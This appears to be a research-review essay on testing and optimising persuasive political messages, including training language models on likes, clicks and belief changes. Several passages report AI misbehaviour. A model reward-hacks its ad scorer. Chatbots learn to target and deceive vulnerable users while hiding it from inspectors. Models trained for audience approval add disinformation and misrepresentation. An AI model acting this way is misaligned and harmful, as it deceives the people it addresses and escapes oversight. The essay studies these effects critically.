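The Instagram study comes closest to separating deliberate alteration from selection. Its comparison with Twitter links the rise of the altered tags to the ban, and many users clearly altered them on purpose. Selection may have driven later changes, since the more heavily altered tags got more likes. The data begin about 15 months before the ban, so researchers could check which of the 672 altered spellings already existed as typing errors or jokes. A spelling that was rare before the ban and common after it would most closely resemble a virus variant that escapes immunity.

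Redesign and selection can also be hard to distinguish, because authors learn from the reactions to their earlier posts. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* describes an analysis of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When an outraged tweet received twice as much positive feedback as usual, its author was 2 to 3 percent more likely to express outrage the next day.

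When a framing survives correction, the simplest explanation is often that the correction never came or came late. Most of the false election claims in NewsGuard's sample had no visible note, so they could have spread without wording that resists correction. Slaughter and colleagues found that the posts slowest to receive a note had done nearly all their spreading before it arrived.

Donati and Song controlled the resistance by assigning hostile comments at random, but they kept the post the same. Randomising the post's wording as well would show whether some framings keep readers' support when the same hostile comments turn readers against other framings.

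## How much more persuasive does testing make a message?

Political campaigns in the United States already test ads in experiments that measure persuasion instead of clicks. Before buying airtime, a campaign can pay a testing company to show several ads to randomly chosen people and ask them how they intend to vote. Campaigns keep most of the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rare exception, an archive of 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through the company Swayable around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents.

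### How much the ads differed

Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned each to watch either one of the campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service video about smoking. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. An ad's persuasion effect is the average rating among its viewers minus the average rating in the placebo group.

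All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The researchers had every candidate ad test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out the failures. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and the other four did the analysis.

An ad's measured effect combines its true effect with chance, because a group of a few hundred viewers may happen to include more of the candidate's supporters. Statisticians can calculate how much the measured effects would vary if all the ads were equally good. Any variation beyond that reflects real differences between ads, which the table gives as a standard deviation.

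| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The article's text rounds the 2018 spread to 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. If true effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the presidential ads had effects between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The evidence that the ads' effects differed is borderline for the 2020 races below the presidency, but strong for the other two groups.

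### Why theories could not pick the winners

Students rated the ads on features that academics or campaign staff expected to matter, including tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and production quality. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether ads with a given feature were more persuasive. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a statistically significant effect in the same direction every time. Pushier ads, which told viewers more bluntly what to think, improved opinions of the candidate more in both groups of 2020 races, but they had no consistent effect on vote choice. Reactance would predict that pushier ads persuade less, but the students often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

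The ads' main features together accounted for 32 percent of the variation in their effects on vote choice in 2018, 39 percent in the 2020 races below the presidency, and none in the presidential race. But the features associated with success changed between elections, so a campaign that applied the lessons of 2018 in 2020 would often have chosen badly. A negative tone gave the ads no dependable advantage, although negative headlines got more clicks at Upworthy.

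Hewitt and colleagues suggest that voters' concerns shift and that an ad's effect depends on what else voters have heard. An ad about a candidate's experience may work differently after an opponent has attacked that experience. The archive also contains only ads that somebody thought worth making, so it won't show the harm of any bad technique that professionals already avoid.

These shifts limit how much an evolutionary search can build on results from earlier elections. Results may be more stable within a single election. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time.

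### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

If a campaign tests *k* variants and runs the one with the highest score, its expected gain over an average variant is:

gain = spread of true effects × √reliability × expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between the variants. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for pure noise. The last factor is how many standard deviations above the mean, on average, the highest of *k* random draws from a bell curve will be.

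The formula contains a square root because noise has two effects. It spreads the scores out, which puts the top score further above the average by a factor of 1 ÷ √reliability. But only a fraction of that gap is real, and on average this fraction equals the reliability. Multiplying the two gives √reliability.

The next table uses the figures for the 2020 presidential ads and assumes a reliability of 0.5.

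| Variants tested | Expected maximum | True gain over the average ad (points) | Winner's true effect (points) | Winner's measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.78 | 1.63 | 2.41 |

Testing ten variants gives the campaign an ad about 44 percent more persuasive than the average one, a gain of 0.37 points. Testing a thousand raises the gain to only 0.78 points, which makes the winning ad a third more persuasive than the best of ten. If ads' effects varied as much as they did in 2018, the gains would be 1.5 points for ten variants and 3.3 for a thousand.

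The winner's score also overstates its true effect, because a variant usually comes first partly by luck. With a reliability of 0.5, half of its measured lead over the average is luck. The best of a thousand variants would score 2.41 points in its test, but its true effect would be only 1.63 points. To get an unbiased estimate, the campaign has to test the winner again on new people.

The table assumes that the campaign recruits more respondents as it adds variants. If it instead splits a fixed number of respondents among the variants, enough to give a reliability of 0.5 with ten variants, each score becomes mostly noise as the number of variants grows. The gain falls to 0.26 points with a hundred variants and 0.11 with a thousand. A bandit method would reduce this loss by dropping weak variants early.

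The formula treats variants as independent draws from one bell curve. Rewordings of the same incinerator post probably differ less than ads by different teams, so the gain from choosing among them would be smaller. But a campaign can also reword the winner and test again, and the gains will add up if the new versions keep some of the winner's advantage. Hewitt and colleagues compared separate ads, so their results don't show how much of that advantage a reworded version keeps.

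### From the survey to the ballot box

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign to estimate what testing is worth in votes. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote per $200, an ad costs $15,000 to make, and each test respondent costs $2.50. They set the spread of true effects at about half the average effect.

| Media budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes with the best use of testing | Increase |
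|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the budget on making and testing ads. Testing favours rich campaigns because they can afford more of it and show the winning ad to more people. For vote choice in 2020, however, the spread in the ads' effects was only about 40 percent of the average effect, so such campaigns would gain less from testing than the simulation suggests.

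The simulation also converts survey effects into votes. The researchers estimate that an ad's effect is about 100 times as large in a survey as in the field. People in a survey have agreed to watch, and they answer at once, whereas voters can ignore an ad or forget it before polling day. A gain of 0.37 points in the survey would become about 0.004 points, or roughly four votes per 100,000 viewers. Campaigns can show an ad to millions of people, so even this small gain might matter in a very close election.

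The conversion assumes all effects shrink by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. If the most persuasive ad in the survey is also the one people forget fastest, the campaign may choose the wrong ad.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential ads on 34,000 people in 59 experiments during the 2016 campaign. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which is close to the 0.85 in Swayable's presidential tests but not statistically distinguishable from zero. They found no strong evidence that some ads worked better than others, but with only a few hundred people in most groups, they could easily have missed a spread as small as 0.34 points.

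Their results also show how misleading the top score can be. Most of the ads were attacks meant to lower opinions of a candidate. The average ad moved opinions in the intended direction by 0.05 on a five-point scale, while the highest estimate for any ad was 0.43, according to the *Errata* to the article. Coppock and colleagues warn that if journals published only the statistically significant results, a few large effects would remain, and theorists would invent explanations for them.

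Experiments in real campaigns have found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, combined 49 field experiments on contacts such as mail and door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate was that these contacts had essentially no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) gives their most likely figure as one voter persuaded in 800 and their optimistic figure as one in 175. Voters often forgot early persuasion by election day, and tactics that worked early usually stopped working closer to the election.

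The main exceptions came from testing. Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation, ran early experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. Using the results to decide whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than relying on polls and intuition, and it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in another state's Senate race. The gain came from choosing the audience, not from rewording the message. These are the best cases, so they may partly reflect luck, although follow-up studies found that the same groups stayed persuadable until election day.

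Online ads have had similarly small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) displayed ads more than 1.1 million times in a field experiment and found little effect on a party's share of the vote. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), about 140 mostly friendly political ads on Facebook or Instagram barely changed people's attitudes during the 2020 campaign. An experimental anti-Trump campaign that year aimed to show people ads an average of 754 times each over eight months, The Psychologist reports. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded from the experiment that even large digital campaigns probably have only a modest effect on which side's supporters turn out.

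Barrett and McGregor (2025) point out in *No Better Than Soup?* that campaigns use Facebook ads to raise money and collect email addresses as well as to persuade. An ad that changes no votes may still have served one of those other purposes.

Testing has become more common since the archive began. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest US House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. The archive ends in 2020, so it can't show whether campaigns in the 2026 midterms got better at choosing ads.

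### Matching messages to people

A campaign can also choose the message that works best on each group, instead of one message for everyone. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, found that choosing messages by one personal attribute gave a persuasive advantage. Adding more attributes, such as age and moral values on top of ideology, did not increase it. The advantage varied substantially in size between the two policies they studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment that modelled a different kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", meaning targeting on several attributes at once.

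Noise may be part of the reason. Two attributes with three categories each divide respondents into nine groups, so each group contains only about a ninth of a message's test viewers. The campaign then chooses a winner for each group from much less reliable scores. The same message may also be best for most groups.

Using language models to write a separate message for each reader has not clearly made messages more persuasive either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one, though both kinds changed attitudes.

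*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favourable to ads that match a reader's personality. Its simulation suggests that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people per 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded when they rate an ad's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, which is weaker evidence than a change in their own views. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-matched ads.

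### When the platform runs the test

A campaign can also test variants with platforms' advertising tools, which randomly divide users into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B. But within each group, the platform's software still chooses who sees the ad, based partly on who seems likely to respond to it. Braun and Schwartz (2024) examine this problem, known as divergent delivery, in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

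Ad software can make the worse ad win by showing the two ads to different mixes of people. Suppose 5 percent of parents and 1.5 percent of other people would click on the incinerator ad about cost, while 4 percent of parents and 1 percent of other people would click on the ad about the school. The cost ad is better with both groups. But the software classifies the school ad as one for parents, so parents make up 80 percent of the people who see it and only 20 percent of those who see the cost ad. The school ad then gets a click-through rate of 3.4 percent and the cost ad 2.2 percent.

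Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery when they worked with the City of Detroit to test 14 Facebook ads, most of them for city jobs. All the ads targeted the same audience. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. An advertiser could correct for a difference in gender, but the software also selects people by traits that advertisers cannot see, so equal numbers of men and women would not show that the audiences were alike.

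A control group for each ad doesn't solve the problem. If the platform withholds ad A from some people who would otherwise have seen it, the advertiser learns A's effect on A's audience. Doing the same for ad B gives B's effect on B's audience. The two effects may still differ because the audiences differ.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often the groups compared in Meta's ad tests contain different kinds of people. Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 percent of the differences in audience characteristics exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, 0.16 percent of the differences exceeded it.

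Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving every ad the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding and placement settings. Burtch and colleagues found no detectable imbalance in tests that met their strictest conditions, but only three tests in the sample did, plus 17 more from a two-year search. They also argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because it shows how each ad would perform in normal use. That helps a shop decide which ad to keep running on Facebook, but not a campaign that wants to learn which argument to print on a leaflet. An engagement-ranked feed also shows each variant to different people, so a variant's success there is weak evidence about its wording.

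Even with identical audiences, the ad that gets the most clicks may not be the most persuasive. Few studies measure both engagement and persuasion for the same messages, and *Social Advertising Effectiveness in Driving Action* notes that the link between engagement and behaviour such as donating has received little attention. Coffman describes one direct comparison in *Putting Metrics to the Test*. Swayable and the media strategists Harmony Labs promoted 18 videos about progressive causes on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. They also ran randomised tests on 10,000 people to measure how much each video changed opinions. They found no correlation between engagement and persuasion.

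Swayable sells persuasion tests, so it benefits from this result. The sample of 18 videos is also too small to rule out a moderate link. In a sample that size, a correlation has to be above about 0.47 to be statistically distinguishable from chance, and noise in the persuasion scores would make any real correlation look weaker.

Even if engagement were moderately correlated with persuasion, it would be a poor way to select persuasive messages. When a campaign selects on a proxy, the correlation between the proxy and the true persuasion effect replaces √reliability in the formula. If that correlation were 0.3, choosing the most engaging of a thousand presidential ads would gain about 0.33 points of persuasion, less than the 0.37 points gained by choosing the best of ten with the survey test in the table.

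## What changes when a language model writes the versions and learns from the response?

A campaign can ask a language model for a thousand versions of a leaflet and have them the same day. Having more versions doesn't help much by itself, since the best of a thousand ads would be only about a third more persuasive than the best of ten. The model becomes more useful when the results of one round influence what it writes in the next.

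### Supplying, rewriting and training

The campaign against the incinerator could use a model in three ways. Staff could ask for ten new leaflet texts every week without telling the model how earlier ones did. They could paste last week's winner into the prompt and ask for ten variations. Or they could train the model on the test results, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Pasting in a winner affects only what the model writes in response to that prompt, while the effects of training persist and can carry over to new subjects.

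Rewriting and training both affect the part of the Price equation that measures change during copying. When residents retell a message, their changes may help or hurt it, but a model with access to the results tends to change the message in ways that have succeeded before.

The figures for the 2020 presidential ads can be used to estimate how much rewriting winners could matter. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.85 points, and the best of ten would have a true effect of 1.22. Suppose a campaign tests ten texts a week for four weeks. If all forty are written from scratch, the best should have a true effect of about 1.37 points. If each week's texts are instead rewrites of the previous week's winner, and on average keep half of its lead over the other week's average, the fourth winner should reach 1.77 points. That is more than the 1.63 expected from the best of a thousand texts written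 from scratch. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that rewrites differ from one another as much as separate ads do. The one-half is only a guess, and a model trained on the results might keep more of the lead or even improve on the winner.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) applied the rewriting method to debating. It evolved written debate strategies over 20 generations and used tournament ratings to find the best ones, without retraining the model that followed them. The ratings are essential because a model that repeatedly rewrites a text without scores mostly drifts towards a standard style.

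### Learning from likes

Training a model on results requires a large number of messages that differ in wording and little else. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found them on Twitter, where companies often post nearly the same thing twice and one version gets more likes. From 180 million tweets by company accounts, they extracted about 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had posted similar content within 45 days, with clearly different numbers of likes.

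These pairs are the basis of a benchmark called PersuasionBench. Its central task, which the researchers call "transsuasion", is to rewrite a tweet that got few likes so that it would get more, while keeping its meaning. In some versions of the task the model may also add or change a picture. In others it may change the framing as well as the wording, by stressing a different aspect of the same subject, as when one iPhone ad is about the battery and another about the camera.

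Small models trained on the pairs of tweets outperformed models 13 to 100 times their size, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They improved further when trained on machine-written explanations of why one tweet had done better. The skill also carried over to other kinds of text, such as web pages and debates.

Using pairs from the same account makes sense because who posts a tweet predicts its reach better than what it says. But nobody assigned the wordings at random, so one tweet may have got more likes because a popular account reposted it. Singh and colleagues scored the rewrites by comparing them with the real tweet that did better and by asking models and people to judge them, but didn't post them to see how many likes they would get. Despite the benchmark's name, its data measure likes rather than persuasion.

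### Learning from clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta trained to help businesses write Facebook ads and tested on real users. An advertiser types a text and the tool suggests new versions. The advertiser can select up to five texts, edit them or ignore the suggestions, and Facebook's software then favours the ones that do best. Earlier models behind the tool had learned by imitating rewrites that followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and their training included no information about which rewrites people click.

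The researchers began with ads for which businesses had written several texts by hand while keeping the picture and target audience the same. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. There were about 7 million pairs, and each text was shown at least 2,000 times.

They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score that predicts how well it will do. The scores are linked to the pairs by the Bradley–Terry formula:

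probability that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and about 57 percent if A's score is higher by 0.3. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded winners as well as possible.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the error comes from noise in the records. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent and each is shown 2,000 times, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 64 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge could not beat that figure on such pairs. Divergent delivery may also have decided some of the recorded winners.

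The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. AdLlama wrote ad texts, and the reward model scored them. The full reward was:

reward = score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far AdLlama's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. α (alpha) and β (beta) set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty was necessary because the model tended to write overly long texts. The drift penalty discourages odd text that happens to score well.

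The penalties did not fully solve this problem. After a certain point in training, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model being trained exploits errors in the reward model. The team therefore chose an earlier version of AdLlama, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

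For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent. The size of the gain is quite uncertain, because the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent.

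AdLlama's users also created 18.5 percent more variants, but they didn't create more ads. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving Facebook's software more texts to choose from. Both groups had an AI tool, so the trial compares two ways of training a model and doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

The trial measured clicks, not beliefs. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, regard clicks as only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks are probably an even weaker guide to whether a campaign changes beliefs.

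AdLlama also had only one round of training on results, which came from ads that people had written. The researchers suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which would let it adapt to new trends and try formats that no advertiser had used. The trial is good evidence that training on engagement increases engagement, but it didn't test repeated rounds of training.

### Learning from changes of mind

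A campaign could train a model on changes in belief instead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this as part of a study of 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how much various changes to the model added to its effect.

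| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to build the model | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (may be zero) |
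| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The reward model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's belief. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest prediction, so variants were selected before any person saw them. This selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

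Imitating about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations hardly helped. Some of them may have ranked highly because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case they contained little worth copying. The reward model was also trained on failed conversations, so it could learn what distinguished them from successful ones.

The reward model increased persuasiveness less for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to select from. The same limit would apply to a campaign that asks one model for a thousand leaflets and gets similar ones.

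How well an instruction works also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction about facts and evidence to newer models and found no benefit overall. With GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A campaign that switches models may therefore need to retest its prompts, much as campaigns had to relearn after 2018 which kinds of ad worked.

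### Conversations and single posts

The effects in the table come from conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. In the same study, some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversations were more persuasive than the message, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, updated to October 2025) cites a similar figure of about 6 points for single messages. It also cites research in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants.

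Language models are now more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that.

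The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write short replies at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The model then did no better than debaters the researchers had coached on how it argued. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion.

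A post in a feed has room for only one or two claims, such as "They are building it 400 metres from your child's school." So models' advantage over experts in conversation probably doesn't carry over to posts, where a good copywriter may do as well. But a model can write far more posts than a copywriter, and it can reply to everyone who comments, which turns a post into a conversation.

Comparisons with campaign ads need the same caution. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, and the models typically wrote more than 600 words.

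People in these studies had also agreed to talk to a model for pay. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that a chatbot persuades each person about as well as a video ad, but that getting voters to talk to it costs so much that ads remain easier to use on a large scale. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the debate participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

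### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A model trained to change beliefs may not be the best at changing what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

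The versions of the model that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the strategies ranked differently on the two outcomes. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies was best for signatures, at 23.7 points.

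Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. In the incinerator campaign, a model trained on survey answers might learn to win over undecided residents, and one trained on signatures might learn to get residents who already oppose the incinerator to act. A model that is good at one of these tasks would not necessarily be good at the other.

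### What the score leaves out

Training improves whatever the score measures, and other qualities can get worse. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Using the reward model to pick replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

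The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A score based on changes in belief therefore rewards additional claims and hardly penalises false ones.

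Some readers are also easier to manipulate than others, and a model can learn who they are. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them and behaved properly with everyone else. Such a model is hard to catch, since an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

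That work was about chatbots that please the person they are talking to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience, which is closer to how a feed works. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They used two open models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

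For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated an audience by playing 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character chose between the two versions. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to produce the version that most characters preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each character said about the two versions.

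Qwen models trained with text feedback wrote posts that beat the untrained model's posts 57.5 percent of the time. For Llama, the figure was 52.4 percent. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the texts for several kinds of bad behaviour, and the table gives the percentage of texts in which it found each kind.

| Behaviour | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
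|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

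The paper's abstract reports that disinformation in posts rose by 188.6 percent. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, although its posts also became more popular with the audience. So competing for likes doesn't always make a model less truthful.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because the check only detected numbers that were not in the source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78, but it would miss a false accusation without any figures. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to tell how many cases it missed.

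The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increases in populist language and exaggerated sales claims are therefore the more dependable findings.

To test whether real people shared the simulated audience's taste, the researchers showed them sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), very close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. Only about 38 people made these choices, for 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and did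 not buy anything.

The researchers did not repeat this check for the speeches or the posts, which had the most striking increases. El and Zou note that real users know things from outside the text and might punish invented facts, which could weaken the effect.

### Can models stand in for readers?

Simulated audiences are attractive because they answer at once and cost little, and some results are encouraging. El and Zou cite research by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects in 70 survey experiments. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method developed with Colgate-Palmolive in which models comment on new products and software converts the comments into ratings. Across 57 surveys, the method reproduced people's rankings of personal-care products about 90 percent as reliably as people reproduce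 their own when asked again.

Studies of headlines are less encouraging. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a test by Maiorano in which a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single generic reader did. Adding personas, as in *Moloch's Bargain*, may therefore make a simulation look more realistic without making it more accurate. Simulated effect sizes are also unreliable. The same paper cites one study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline, and another in which a model's raw answers recovered only 39 percent of a real effect at Upworthy. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple correction would remove them.

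Simulated people also seem too easy to persuade. According to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested news articles that a model had rewritten to be more acceptable to Republicans, both on real Republicans and on 176 simulated ones with matching ages, attitudes and media habits. The simulation overestimated how well the rewriting worked. A campaign that relies on such an audience would miss some of the objections that people in the town will have to its leaflet.

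Averages can also hide errors about particular groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites findings by Bisbee and colleagues that simulated survey answers misrepresent how opinions vary within a population. It also cites findings by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that the answers change with the order and labelling of the options.

When researchers test messages on a simulated audience, they should check whether the messages that work best on it also work best on people. They often use checks that don't show this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists checks such as comparing average answers, comparing word choice and reading the explanations that models give.

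In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive to other models that simulated readers. To check the simulation, they asked 45 people to judge from transcripts whether the simulated readers had changed their minds in a reasonable way. The judges found that the readers mostly had, but the study did not test whether the trained models could change the judges' own minds.

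Even a mediocre simulation could be useful if it let a campaign screen far more texts. The formula for choosing the best of several ads implies that picking from a thousand texts with a simulated audience would beat picking from ten with the survey test if the simulated scores had a correlation above about 0.34 with the true effects. This assumes the correlation holds among the highest scores. Reward hacking could prevent that, so the campaign would still have to test its highest-scoring few texts on people before printing one.

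## Do covert influence operations already use this loop?

An influence operation runs the full automated loop only if reactions to its messages change what its model writes next. Platforms and AI companies have published many cases of operations that use AI, but most of the evidence is about how the messages were written. To judge how much of the loop a case shows, it helps to ask who wrote the message variants, what feedback the operators collected, whether that feedback changed the next messages, and what effect anyone measured.

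### Before and after language models

The best-studied operation relied on human writers. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company linked to the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media around the 2016 US election. According to the 2018 US indictment of the agency, staff tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience size, and writers received feedback on how to improve their posts. This resembles the campaign loop, but the indictment doesn't show how much the engagement figures, rather than managers' opinions, determined what the writers produced next.

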